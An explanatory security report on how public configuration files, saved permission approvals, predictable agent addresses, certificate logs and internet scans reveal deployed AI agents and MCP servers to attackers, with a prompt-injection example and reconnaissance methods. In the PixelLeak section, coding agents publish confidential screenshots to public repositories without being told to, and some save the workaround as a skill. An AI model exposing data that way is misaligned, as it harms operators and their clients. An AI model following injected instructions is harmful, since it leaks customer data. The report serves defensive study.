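# Security risks from publicly disclosed configuration and workflow details of deployed AI agents

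## What do operators of AI agents make public, and who can see it?

An AI agent is a language model given tools and instructions to carry out multi-step tasks, such as answering mail or repairing software. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Operators publish configuration files, list tools in open directories, show their setups in talks and blog posts, and leave timestamps wherever the agent posts. Anyone, including an attacker, can read this information. Information gathered from such public sources is called open-source intelligence (OSINT).

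### A support agent and its parts

In a hypothetical example, a company that sells bicycle parts online runs an agent that answers customers' email. The agent reads the support inbox, looks up the sender in the customer records and sends a reply.

The bicycle company's agent has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives before any customer's message. These instructions are to be polite, grant refunds up to fifty pounds and pass anything larger to a member of staff. The agent's model can also call three functions, known as tools: one reads mail, one searches the records and one sends mail. The search tool is provided by an MCP server, a program that connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The protocol's *Specification* (2025) says such a server may offer functions for the model to run, data for it to read and message templates for users.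 It treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the user's explicit consent before an application calls one. In practice, many operators give that consent once, in advance, through preapproval, a setting that lets an agent use a tool or command without asking a person each time. The bicycle company has preapproved all three tools because an agent that needed permission to send every reply would save little work.

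The agent runs on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it every ten minutes to work through a list of tasks: check the inbox, answer new messages and follow up on old ones. The company also keeps a workflow file, which tells an automation service when to run a job, with what inputs and with what permissions. In this case, the job is to run some test conversations whenever a developer edits the system prompt. Together these files and settings make up the agent configuration. The secrets are stored somewhere near them. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to the mailbox, the customer database and the paid account with the model's provider.

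The agent's main weakness is that it reads whatever arrives. A stranger can exploit this through prompt injection, by sending an email worded so that the agent takes it as an instruction, for instance to look up another customer and mail out that person's address. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that convinces a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware.

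The same guidance contains a scenario similar to the bicycle shop. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and fetch account information, then adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, exploits permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The configuration details in this scenario include which component the organisation uses, when the system checks permissions, and which agents run alongside each other. An outsider who could read these details beforehand would have a fair idea of where to begin an attack.

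### Disclosure on purpose, by default and by accident

Deliberate disclosure is the easiest to recognise. The shop's developers might put the agent's configuration in an open repository, describe it at a conference, or list its MCP server in a public registry so that other people's agents can connect. Many developers publish configuration for agents that write software. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers 4,738 repositories with configuration for tools such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. According to Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It*, the official MCP registry gives network addresses for some of the servers it lists, and attackers can use the list as easily as customers can.

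Agent developers decide for themselves what to disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products under six headings, from legal matters to safety, and records which information their developers do and do not share. It covers products rather than individual deployments, so it would not include a particular shop's refund limit or database connection.

Disclosure by default happens when a product's standard behaviour publishes information without any decision by the operator. Many coding agents add a line to each commit (a recorded change to the code) that names the agent as co-author. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), which draws on a list of traces from more than 50 coding agents, developers can switch such marks off. Many evidently leave them on, since the configuration dataset includes 148,519 commits with AI co-authorship marks across 3,392 of its repositories.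 *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found the standard signature of one product, Replit, on 385,668 commits. It also found 355 developers whose author names carried the suffix of another product, Aider.

Some hosting services derive an agent's web address from its project name. Zenity Labs found that when builders keep the name a starter kit suggests, others can guess the address. A server's replies may also include a product banner, a line that names the software. Such details form a fingerprint, a set of observable features that identifies a product or a kind of agent.

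Operators also disclose details by accident. A developer may commit a settings file without noticing the database key in it, or put a monitoring dashboard online without a password. Zenity Labs describes shared ChatGPT and Claude conversations that turned up in search engines, and a publicly reachable agent that gave out a file of personal data, apparently uploaded by its builder as background knowledge. AI developers make such mistakes too. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic left material about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, in an unsecured data cache, where outsiders found it weeks before any announcement.

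One file can belong to two of these groups. For example, the bicycle shop might deliberately publish its tool settings for other retailers to copy and accidentally leave a key in them.

### Knowledge, access and secrets

Suppose a stranger reads the shop's system prompt in an open repository. The stranger now knows the refund limit, the names of the tools, and that the agent can both search customer records and send mail. Reading the prompt has not changed the agent, and the prompt alone does not give anyone access to any system.

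Access means being able to give the agent text to read or make it act. Everyone already has some access to this agent because the shop advertises its support address. Someone who has never seen the repository can still attempt a prompt injection, but with less idea of what to ask for. By contrast, if staff use an agent on an internal network, publishing its system prompt could inform thousands of readers without giving any of them access.

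A secret may let its holder bypass the agent. With the database key, an attacker can query customer records directly, without being subject to the refund limit or staff approval. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that someone using a stolen agent identity can invoke sensitive operations while bypassing behavioural guardrails. It adds that theft becomes possible when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The shop can cancel a leaked key and issue another, but if people learn how its agent works, it can only rebuild the agent so that the knowledge matters less.

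### Reconnaissance and the ATLAS catalogue

Reconnaissance is learning about a target before attacking it. Passive reconnaissance involves no contact with the target, as in reading the shop's repository on a code-hosting site. Writing to the support address to see whether the answer sounds automated is active reconnaissance, because the attacker contacts the target. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit, lists this method under Active Scanning.

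For the defender, the two kinds differ mostly in how much warning they give. A probing email arrives in the shop's own inbox, but the shop will notice little or nothing when someone reads a third-party site. MITRE notes that an operator that hosts the material itself may learn something about who fetched it. Attackers can also move from one kind to the other, for example by working out an agent's likely address from naming habits, which requires no contact, and then trying it.

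ATLAS groups techniques by purpose. Several deal with agent configuration, including one on tampering with it. The three relevant to disclosure involve obtaining or reading the configuration.

*AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0002.002), which MITRE added in April 2026, covers files that anyone can obtain. It names four kinds:

- system prompts
- tool configuration, including MCP settings
- skills and workflows, which often combine instructions with scripts
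- environment and deployment settings

MITRE places the entry under Resource Development, which also covers renting servers, rather than under Reconnaissance. On this view, a public configuration file is something an attacker acquires and uses later.

*Discover AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0084) concerns agents on the victim's own system. The attacker reads a dashboard or a settings file there, or asks the agent which tools it has. Sub-entries cover the agent's data sources, its tools, the events that trigger it, and its call chains, which are the paths by which text from a user or a model can end up running as code. According to the sub-entry on tools, a list of tools shows an attacker which outside data the agent can reach and whether it can send mail, which offers a way to carry stolen data out. The bicycle shop's agent can reach outside data and send mail.

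*Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0083) covers only secrets. For convenience, operators often leave keys in places less protected than a dedicated secret manager, and a key found there can give access to systems well beyond the agent.

These entries match the distinction between knowledge, access and secrets only loosely. A public file may reveal both knowledge and secrets, so its entry refers to the other two. ATLAS also files AML.T0084 under Discovery, which mainly covers attackers who already have a foothold, although anyone can question an agent that talks to the public. MITRE grades the evidence for all three techniques as "Demonstrated". Active Scanning has the higher grade, "Realized", which means attackers have used it in real incidents. MITRE nonetheless advises operators to limit what they disclose about agents' tools, configuration and workflows. This has a drawback,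 because open traces also help outsiders oversee AI.

### What an outsider can see of a running agent

When operators publish nothing, what outsiders can see depends on where the agent runs. Bollinger and colleagues examined four types of deployment to study how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. But their observer has no inside access, and most attackers start from the same position. The table shows their findings.

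| Deployment | Where the agent runs | What an outsider may see | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise | Memory and tools in a cloud environment that the operator governs; model reached through a commercial service | Almost nothing, short of a failure: a misconfigured dashboard, an exposed trace file, staff using unapproved AI tools | Logs of reasoning and tool use, billing |
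| Embedded in a vendor's product | In the client's cloud, under the vendor's design | The vendor's general security standing; lists of software components, if the vendor publishes them | The model's logs and patterns across clients, which only the vendor sees |
| Hybrid | Tools, files and memory on the operator's machines; reasoning at a model provider | Connections to the model provider, for someone placed to watch the network | Commands and file access on the local machine |
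| Fully local | Entirely on the operator's hardware | Close to nothing; flaws or leaked data in public code, if the agent works on such code | Nearly everything else |

The bicycle shop's agent is a cloud-hosted enterprise agent, a type that Bollinger and colleagues call "almost entirely opaque" from outside. The model's provider has a record of each reasoning step, and the operator's monitoring system has a record of each tool use, but outsiders can't access either. Some providers let enterprise customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. An outside attacker would normally find nothing to work with in a well-run agent of this type and would have to wait for a mistake.

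Hybrid agents leave a visible trace as they work. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in a terminal on the developer's machine while its reasoning happens on Anthropic's servers, so every step produces a connection to a known provider. An internet service provider or the network's owner can see those connections far more easily than a casual observer can. And because so many developers now use such services, an observer can learn little from the volume of traffic alone.

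Bollinger and colleagues also sort traces into three tiers by the access they require. Open traces, such as activity in public repositories and reports in incident databases, are available to anyone with standard tools. Semi-open traces require a position on a platform or network. Closed traces require internal access, legal process or physical presence at the machine. They are by far the richest because a trace file can record an agent's reasoning, inputs, outputs and tool calls step by step. An accident can suddenly make a closed trace open, and a single exposed trace file may reveal more than years of commit marks.

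The open tier may be shrinking. One security engineer said in an interview that developers increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public repositories because they don't trust its quality enough to sign it. This is one person's impression. The hundreds of thousands of marked commits show that developers still publish a lot of this code, but not whether they are withholding more of it than before.

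Bollinger and colleagues call their scheme a first attempt. They based it on published literature and four interviews, and much of that literature describes traces that systems could produce but not how many survive in practice or for how long. The scheme also omits who can write to the agent, which matters a great deal to an attacker. Even if outsiders cannot read the bicycle shop's logs, for example, anyone can still send mail to its inbox.

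## What do agent configuration files in public repositories reveal?

Much of a coding agent's behaviour comes from files stored alongside the code it works on. When a developer makes the repository public, those files become public too, usually as plain text. An outsider can then read which instructions the operator gave the agent, which programs it may start and where it may act without asking. The agent's actual behaviour can differ considerably from what these files specify.

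### File types

In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), who both work on security at Google, sort the files around a coding agent into four groups, by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. They are concerned with attackers who plant malicious files for an agent to trust, but the grouping is also convenient for reading legitimate files.

A coding agent reads its instruction files at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* lists the names that different products use for these files, including CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI and AGENTS.md for OpenAI Codex-style tools. The files typically describe how developers build and test the project, what the agent should leave alone and which jobs need a person's approval. Radware also found credentials in them. In one respect this is worse than having a password in an ordinary settings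 file, because the agent reads the whole instruction file, including the password, as it works.

A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task. If the bicycle shop published its skill for handling returns, it would reveal the whole procedure, including the point at which the agent stops checking and issues a refund. A subagent definition describes a helper that the main agent can pass work to. A reader who has several of these definitions can see how the operator has divided up the job.

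Permission settings list the tools and commands an agent can use without asking, those it must ask about, and those it can never use. An attacker can read them to learn which actions run without human approval. The security company UpGuard, which studied 18,470 Claude Code configuration files from public repositories, points out that Claude Code may itself propose a rule that allows a command with any arguments. A developer who meant to approve one download can end up approving downloads from anywhere, so a broad rule is weak evidence that anyone chose it deliberately.

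An MCP declaration lists each tool server, the package or address it comes from and often the variable that holds its key, so a reader can work out which outside systems the agent connects to. Some developers write the key itself into the file. SC Media reports that GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted more than 24,000 secrets in public MCP configurations in the protocol's first full year. Connection settings can also show where an agent's data goes. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe two settings files that sent Claude Code's requests to a third-party proxy instead of Anthropic, each with an access key written into it. Such a file in a company's repository would show that the company's prompts and source code were probably passing through a third party's server.

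Hooks run a command automatically at a set moment, for example after the agent edits a file. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra mention them among the connections, but they have more in common with files that execute, such as the task files that some editors run when a developer opens a project. Workflow files also execute, and attackers have exploited public ones. Hooks show which checks and records the operator has automated, but the operator may also run checks on a server that never appears in the repository.

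Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra use "files that extend" to mean editor and browser extensions, which are third-party code that often has broad access to local files and credentials. These files reveal the least about the agent itself, though a project's list of recommended extensions may show what else runs on its developers' machines.

### A configuration line by line

Suppose the bicycle shop publishes six lines of configuration. The notation here is invented and simpler than any real product's.

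| Line | What it states | What follows | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| `instructions: refund up to £50, pass larger claims to Dana` | The limit and a colleague's name | Small claims probably never reach a person | Whether the payment system enforces the limit too |
| `allow: read_mail, search_records, send_mail` | The agent may use all three tools without asking | One agent reads strangers' mail, sees customer records and can write to people outside | Whether a filter checks outgoing mail |
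| `allow: python *` | The agent may run any Python program | It can do roughly what its user account can do | What that account can reach |
| `mcp: order-search, key from RECORDS_KEY` | The tool server's package, with no version, and the variable that holds its key | A fresh install may bring in a newer release; the key itself sits elsewhere | Which release the shop runs today |
| `hook: after send_mail, run log_reply` | A script runs after each reply | The shop probably keeps some record of replies | Whether anyone reads it |
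| `subagent: fraud_check` | A helper exists, with no description | Some products will ignore it | Which product the shop uses, and so whether any fraud check runs |

A stranger could have guessed some of this without the file, because a support agent has to read and send mail, and most look up customers somehow. The refund limit, Dana's name and the permission to run any Python program are much harder to guess. A sensible developer would be least likely to expect the Python permission in a support agent, and an attacker who had not read about it might never try to use it.

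One doubt hangs over the whole table. The shop may have written the file for a demonstration, or stopped using it months ago.

### Unpinned packages and broad permissions

Missing version numbers and sweeping permissions appear in a sizeable minority of real configurations. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,171 public GitHub repositories scanned in September 2026. They started with 9,295 candidates and discarded, among others, 3,065 with no agent component and 1,633 with only instruction files. Of the remainder, 2,660 were assembled setups with at least two kinds of component, and 511 were collections of skills. The median setup had six components and about 7,000 tokens, perhaps 5,000 words, which an outsider could read in under half an hour.

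A scanner searched each repository for fixed patterns, three of which concern security. A second program rechecked what the scanner flagged, a language model resolved disputed cases, and one author reviewed the results by hand.

| Security exposure | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
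| Broad permission to execute commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad preapproval of tools in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | |

The figure in the first row depends heavily on the denominator. Only 1,063 of the setups have any MCP configuration, and almost a quarter of those leave at least one package unpinned.

Pinning a package means specifying the exact version, or a checksum of the exact contents, that the agent should run. Without a pin, the installer picks a version, commonly the newest. If someone hijacks the package and publishes a malicious release, new installations may fetch it even if the operator's repository hasn't changed. Some installers reuse a copy they already have, which can delay the change. An unpinned line can therefore show an attacker a package whose takeover might affect this operator. A pinned line carries a smaller risk, since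 it gives the exact version and lets a reader look up which published flaws apply to it. Pinning a package also doesn't fix the versions of its dependencies unless the operator records those too.

The other two exposures involve preapproval. A broad execution permission lets the agent run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, without asking. Kapner and colleagues are concerned about an agent that reads an untrusted instruction and already has permission to carry it out. Preapproval in a skill is less dangerous than the file suggests, at least in Claude Code, where it ends at the user's next message. Other products may treat the same line differently or ignore it.

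Even an expert can easily misread a configuration file. Many settings allow the agent to use `find`, a standard utility that searches for files and can also run another program on each file it finds. The scanner therefore treated permission to use `find` with any arguments as permission to run anything. But according to Claude Code's documentation, a wildcard approval of `find` does not cover the forms that run programs or delete files. The second program made the same mistake because the same team wrote both programs with the same assumption. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings, 36 from settings and 26 from skills.

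An attacker who reads the file without the documentation can make the same error, and the correct reading also depends on the product's version. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored a project setting that used to turn off its permission prompts. Someone who finds that setting in a public repository can't tell whether it has any effect without knowing which version the developer runs. Claude Code also skips a named subagent that lacks a description. If the bicycle shop used Claude Code, its `fraud_check` would never run, and an attacker who relied on the file would wrongly expect it to.

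Inference across several files was even less accurate. An experimental rule was designed to detect setups in which one component could read credentials and pass them to another that sent data out. It flagged six repositories, all incorrectly. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it, and in the sixth the rule misclassified code that counts tokens (the units of text a model processes) as credential access. Six cases are few, but they suggest that a plausible attack chain inferred from public files may well be wrong.

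Kapner and colleagues distinguish between what a file declares, what the documentation says the declaration does, and what happens in a deployment. They counted declarations and consulted documentation, but collected no data on deployments. An agent with a broad permission may run in a sealed environment with no credentials, or under a company policy that overrides the file. The 15.4% is therefore the share of setups with a line worth reviewing, and doesn't measure how many attackers could exploit.

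The hand review only partly supports the labels. The reviewer agreed with 93.3% of the recorded verdicts, but with only 70.7% of the 157 that had needed a language model's ruling, which is weak agreement after correcting for chance. These cases have little effect on the totals. In all, 17.9% of setups had at least one security exposure or one of three kinds of formatting fault, and that rate stays between 17.8% and 18.3% whether every disputed case is rejected or accepted.

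A bigger worry is that the sample favours projects that advertise their agent tooling, because the team found repositories through topic labels, mentions in introductory files, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces. Developers who expect readers may take more care than others, or they may publish loose settings because the project is only a demonstration. The study does not show which is true, and private company configurations may differ from these public ones.

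### Secrets in saved approvals

An attacker can exploit a password in a public file far more easily than a broad permission, which is useful only if several other things go wrong. Coding agents have created a new place where passwords accumulate. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported finding 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, most of them exposed through a convenience feature in Claude Code.

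According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's Manual mode the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands, and the developer can approve an action once or allow it from then on. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), a German account of Apiiro's study, describes a typical case. A developer asks the agent to look something up in a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password, which the command needs to work. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves the whole command verbatim as a permission rule in a local settings file in the project folder. After months of such approvals, the file may hold dozens of commands. Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten of the files larger than 8 kilobytes, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

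Anthropic intends this file to stay on the developer's computer. When Claude Code creates it inside a repository, it adds the file to a personal list of files that git, the version-control system GitHub uses, ignores on that machine. According to KIberblick, this safeguard fails if the developer turns the folder into a repository only later, or copies the project to another computer that has no such list. It also fails if someone has ever committed the file, because git then keeps tracking it and the next upload adds any new approvals to the public copy. A security professional writing for ironPeak had earlier described committing the file after approving commands with a half-second glance, then finding database passwords and access keys in the project's history.

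Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Of these, 1,122, or about 1.1%, held at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the other 1,160 secrets came from older versions in git history, settings files that teams share on purpose and saved transcripts of conversations with agents, so the headline total covers somewhat more than saved approvals.

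The consequences for individual owners could be severe. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets give direct access to a database. The secrets also included 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud service, and their owners included 63 organisations. Apiiro highlighted a database company's own administrator key and the owner password of a database of medical records. It did not test whether the secrets still worked, which would have meant logging in to strangers' systems. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live, but it is unknown how many of the others were.

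Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the product had never removed secrets from saved commands and that the team was looking into it. He also argued that developers must have created and committed the files by hand, since Claude Code tells git to ignore them. Apiiro's data make it hard to maintain that people did all of this manually. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. A co-author mark does not prove that the agent chose to include the file, because a developer may have told it to commit everything.

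Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saves full commands to a project file by default. This settings file has also been exposed outside GitHub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera searched about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and found the file accidentally included in 428 of them, with credentials in 33 of the files. A developer can keep a repository private and still publish the file this way, because the tool that builds a package copies whatever is in the project folder.

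### How easily outsiders find the files, and how old they are

None of these researchers needed special access. UpGuard gathered its 18,470 files from public repositories by January 2026, and Apiiro counted more than five times as many later in the year. The difference does not measure growth, because the teams searched in different ways and UpGuard counted only unique files. Both counts show that one person with an ordinary account can collect thousands of agent configurations. The files are easier to find because products give them standard names and locations, which the agent needs in order to load them.

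Configuration files in public repositories may be out of date. Kapner and colleagues checked agent setups for references to files that did not exist, and flagged 33.1% of the setups. A program then sorted 112 sample alerts, attributing 49 to dead paths, 21 to real files listed under the wrong path, and 42 to files that the agent was supposed to create later. This sorting was exploratory and no human reviewed it, but it suggests that quite a few developers move or delete parts of a project without updating the agent's instructions. An outdated file describes the project as it was at some earlier date, and readers can see how old the instructions are because Git records when each line last changed.

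In half of the repositories where Apiiro found secrets in the settings file, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Deleting the file does not help much, because the old version survives in the project's history and in every copy that other people have made. Developers are also slow to cancel leaked secrets. According to SC Media, GitGuardian found that 64% of those exposed in 2022 were still active in 2025. That figure covers leaks of every kind, and leaks from agents may differ. Still, although old instructions may not be worth an attacker's time, an old configuration file containing a password clearly is.

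### Screenshots that agents made public

In the cases described so far, a person decided to publish a repository and overlooked something inside it. *PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, documents cases in which the agent did the publishing. Glow reported in September 2026 that it had found more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub from developers at over 300 organisations, including a large technology company and a leading AI developer.

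The cause was a gap in GitHub's tools. Developers often ask a coding agent to change how a page looks and attach before-and-after screenshots for a colleague to review. GitHub accepts image uploads through its website, but the agents worked from a command line and had no equivalent for private repositories. Many of them created a second, public repository and put the screenshots there.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Opus 5 on a version of the game Minesweeper in a private repository. The researchers asked for a new header colour and pictures of the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that images from a private repository would appear broken to reviewers and that it had been asked to add only the one page to the project. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere and created a public repository for them. This was a logical way to satisfy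 the request. Nobody had told the agent that the pictures were confidential, and it did not treat the privacy of the original repository as a reason to stop.

The images revealed information that no configuration file would contain. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of a billing page showing a utility company's records. At a financial firm, images and screen recordings showed the internal console for moving money, including a withdrawal screen for a named client. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at a software company had saved the workaround as a skill and were applying it to every task. They uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

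Operators had little chance of noticing the pictures. In 93% of cases, they were in a repository on an employee's personal account, where the company's security staff had no reason to look. Programs that scan for secrets read text and would not have recognised a password in a picture. The manufacturer's billing records were still online when Glow got in touch.

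## How do outsiders find agents and tool servers that were never advertised?

Unlike the files and screenshots on GitHub, which were on a site people search, many agents and MCP servers sit at addresses that their operators gave only to colleagues or to nobody. Bitsight, a security company, can still check the entire internet for one particular product in a few hours, and did so every day for almost two weeks. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Bitsight's João Cruz imagines a careless user who assumes the internet is so large that no one will notice one more assistant.

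Outsiders also guess predictable names, follow links, and read registries and certificate logs. An agent found this way may still require a login and may have no exploitable flaw. Headline counts of "exposed" systems usually include such agents.

### Predictable names

Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* describes how researchers found tens of thousands of agents made with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service that lets office workers build agents with little programming. When someone creates an agent, the service also creates a demonstration web page for it. The page's address combines an identifier for the organisation's workspace, a short prefix and the agent's name.

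Every organisation has a default workspace whose identifier is derived from the organisation's own ID. Microsoft's login system gives that ID to anyone who knows the organisation's domain name. Builders tend to choose obvious names for their agents. The researchers combined these facts, each fairly harmless alone, into a list of likely addresses and tried them. The service replied differently depending on whether an address had an agent that anyone could use, an agent that required a login, or no agent.

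Only the prefix looks random. It can have up to eight characters, but most builders keep the default, which has a fixed opening and three free characters. Each free character can be one of 26 lower-case letters or ten digits, so three give 36³ = 46,656 possibilities, while eight would give 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion. A program making a hundred guesses a second would try every three-character combination in under eight minutes, but would need almost 900 years to try every eight-character one.

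The search time grows with the number of names, so trying a hundred likely names at one organisation would take about 13 hours at the same rate. After the first success, finding more agents takes less work if the organisation's agents share a prefix. Embrace The Red's *Protect Your Copilots*, an independent researcher's account from 2024, shows two agents in one organisation with identical prefixes. Anyone who had found one would only have needed to guess the other's name.

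The same researcher noticed that the naming scheme had changed over time. An earlier version of the product seems to have identified agents only by long random IDs, which are practically impossible to guess. Some later agents had the word "Default" followed by a readable name, with no arbitrary characters to guess. The three-character prefix that came next made agents harder to find than those, but still far easier than the random IDs had.

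A script based on these patterns found several agents in Microsoft's own organisation. Their builders had not published them, so the researcher could not chat with them. Zenity Labs also points out that a public agent isn't necessarily vulnerable. Microsoft has since made a login the default for new agents, but builders can still turn it off. Embrace The Red mentions one builder who turned it off because the login option produced an error message.

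Guessing names also works on other platforms where builders keep the suggested ones, as with the starter kits described earlier. Attackers have also abused the lookups that support this guessing. According to Zenity Labs, AADInternals, a toolkit that used to give anyone details of organisations' Microsoft accounts, now requires a login because automated attacks were using it.

### Links, certificate logs and registries

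An operator who never publicises an agent's address may still reveal it by embedding the agent in a web page. Companies often add a support agent to their site with a frame, which displays one web page inside another, and the outer page's code must contain the inner page's address. Some search engines specialise in recording links between sites, and Zenity Labs used one to find about 5,000 Copilot Studio demonstration pages in a single search. Such a link usually also shows whose agent it is, which can be hard to establish from a server's numeric address alone.

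Ordinary search engines and web archives may hold an address that an employee once posted. Host names can also help outsiders find agents. Microsoft's service includes the workspace identifier in each agent's host name, so Zenity Labs could use standard tools for listing a domain's subdomains to discover workspaces beyond the default ones.

Certificate transparency logs reveal host names that no page links to. A website needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and the organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs so that domain owners can spot fraudulent ones. If the bicycle shop obtains a certificate for an order-search server whose host name contains "mcp", anyone watching the logs can learn the name, perhaps before the developer has finished setting up a login. A certificate that covers all of the shop's subdomains together would not reveal this name.

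Only some entries in the official MCP registry give outsiders an address to try. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of those records, 35.9% gave the address of a remote server. Most named a package for users to install on their own machines, which gives an outsider nothing to connect to.

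### Scans of the whole internet

IPv4, the older and still dominant system of internet addresses, has about 4.3 billion addresses, far fewer than the 2.8 trillion possible eight-character prefixes. Several companies routinely scan every IPv4 address, record how each machine responds, and sell access to the results. Looking up a server in those results is passive reconnaissance, since the server's operator sees only the scanning company's visit.

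The companies recognise a product by matching its fingerprint. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, tested several kinds of fingerprint on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines. The title of the control panel's web page was the simplest to use, because operators rarely change it. The response headers, the page's text and the encryption certificate also worked. The names of the page's files identified the release as well as the product.

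Moving an agent off its default port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections, gives little protection. Only 47.3% of the 17,470 instances in Hunt.io's main sample were on OpenClaw's default port, and the title search found the others. However, scans do miss some servers on shared hosting platforms, where many servers may use one address and respond only to visitors who request the right host name.

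Defenders use the same method. In November 2026, the non-profit Shadowserver announced in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) that it had begun daily scans for 15 products that use AI agents to break into systems. Scanning can find attackers who leave such a product reachable as easily as it finds anyone else.

### Findable, open and vulnerable systems

The share of findable systems that are open to strangers varies widely between products. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports figures from the security company Intruder for several kinds of AI software.

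| Product | Use | Reachable from the internet | Open without a login | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Chat interface for AI models | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |
| Flowise | Building agents and workflows | Over 2,650 | 92 | 3.5% |
| Langflow | Building agents and workflows | Over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Ollama | Running models on one's own hardware | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 32% |

A headline about 12,000 exposed chat interfaces would be true but misleading. But a login does not guarantee safety. In a sample of instances of one AI tool, Marr found that over 90% had serious known vulnerabilities.

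Scans can also reveal which software version a server runs, as they have for n8n, an automation platform that can connect AI agents to other services. Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that the scanning company Censys found 113,926 reachable n8n servers in July 2026. Censys could read the version on 89% of them, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. These servers would interest an attacker because n8n stores credentials for the systems it connects to. But a version number doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on a given server, and Censys says exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

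### How an MCP server lists its tools

An outsider who reaches an MCP server may get a complete description of what it can do. The protocol provides for this because agents must discover tools before they can use them.

The connecting program first sends the protocol version it uses and the features it supports, and the server replies with its own. The program then requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines its inputs. For the bicycle shop's order-search server, an entry might describe `search_records` as a tool that takes an email address or order number and returns the customer's name, address and past purchases. The agent's model relies on these descriptions to choose a tool, so developers have good reason to make them clear.

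A stranger who connects to an MCP server receives the same list of tools as the shop's agent unless the server requires a login, which is optional under the protocol. Strangers can also ask an agent about its tools in conversation, but MCP lists come in a regular format, so a program can collect them from thousands of servers.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, blames the optional login on the protocol's history. MCP servers originally ran mainly on the user's own computer, where the operating system controls who can start a program. Strangers still can't reach those local servers. Developers later began putting servers on the network, and the standard tools let them do so without setting up authentication.

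### Padilla's survey of live servers

Nicolás Padilla, an independent security researcher, used eleven sources to look for MCP servers on four days in July 2026, including certificate logs, sites that host code and packages, three MCP directories and three internet-scanning services. Padilla's software then tried MCP's opening exchange with each address it found to see whether an MCP server responded.

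Most candidates did not lead to a confirmed server. The third run confirmed 464 servers from 3,948 candidates, and the fourth confirmed 296 from about 4,110. Padilla confirmed 640 different servers in all, compared with the roughly 21,000 MCP endpoints that Censys had counted in May. The survey covers a small, non-random part of the population.

Padilla ran security tests on 414 of the servers and found that 380 of them, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a service accept temporary, limited tokens in place of a password. Some of the 380 required a fixed token or key instead, so they were not all open, but some of those tokens were empty or easy to predict. Padilla reports a direct figure for open servers only from the third run, when 106 of the 464, or 23%, let visitors call tools without any credential.

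Even the 91.8% is probably too high for MCP servers in general, because Padilla did not test servers that rejected the first contact with a login error. This excluded many of the better-protected servers.

Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without authentication. A stranger who can use such a tool may be able to take over the machine. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and inputs, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands, so some of the tools may run in a sealed environment with little worth stealing.

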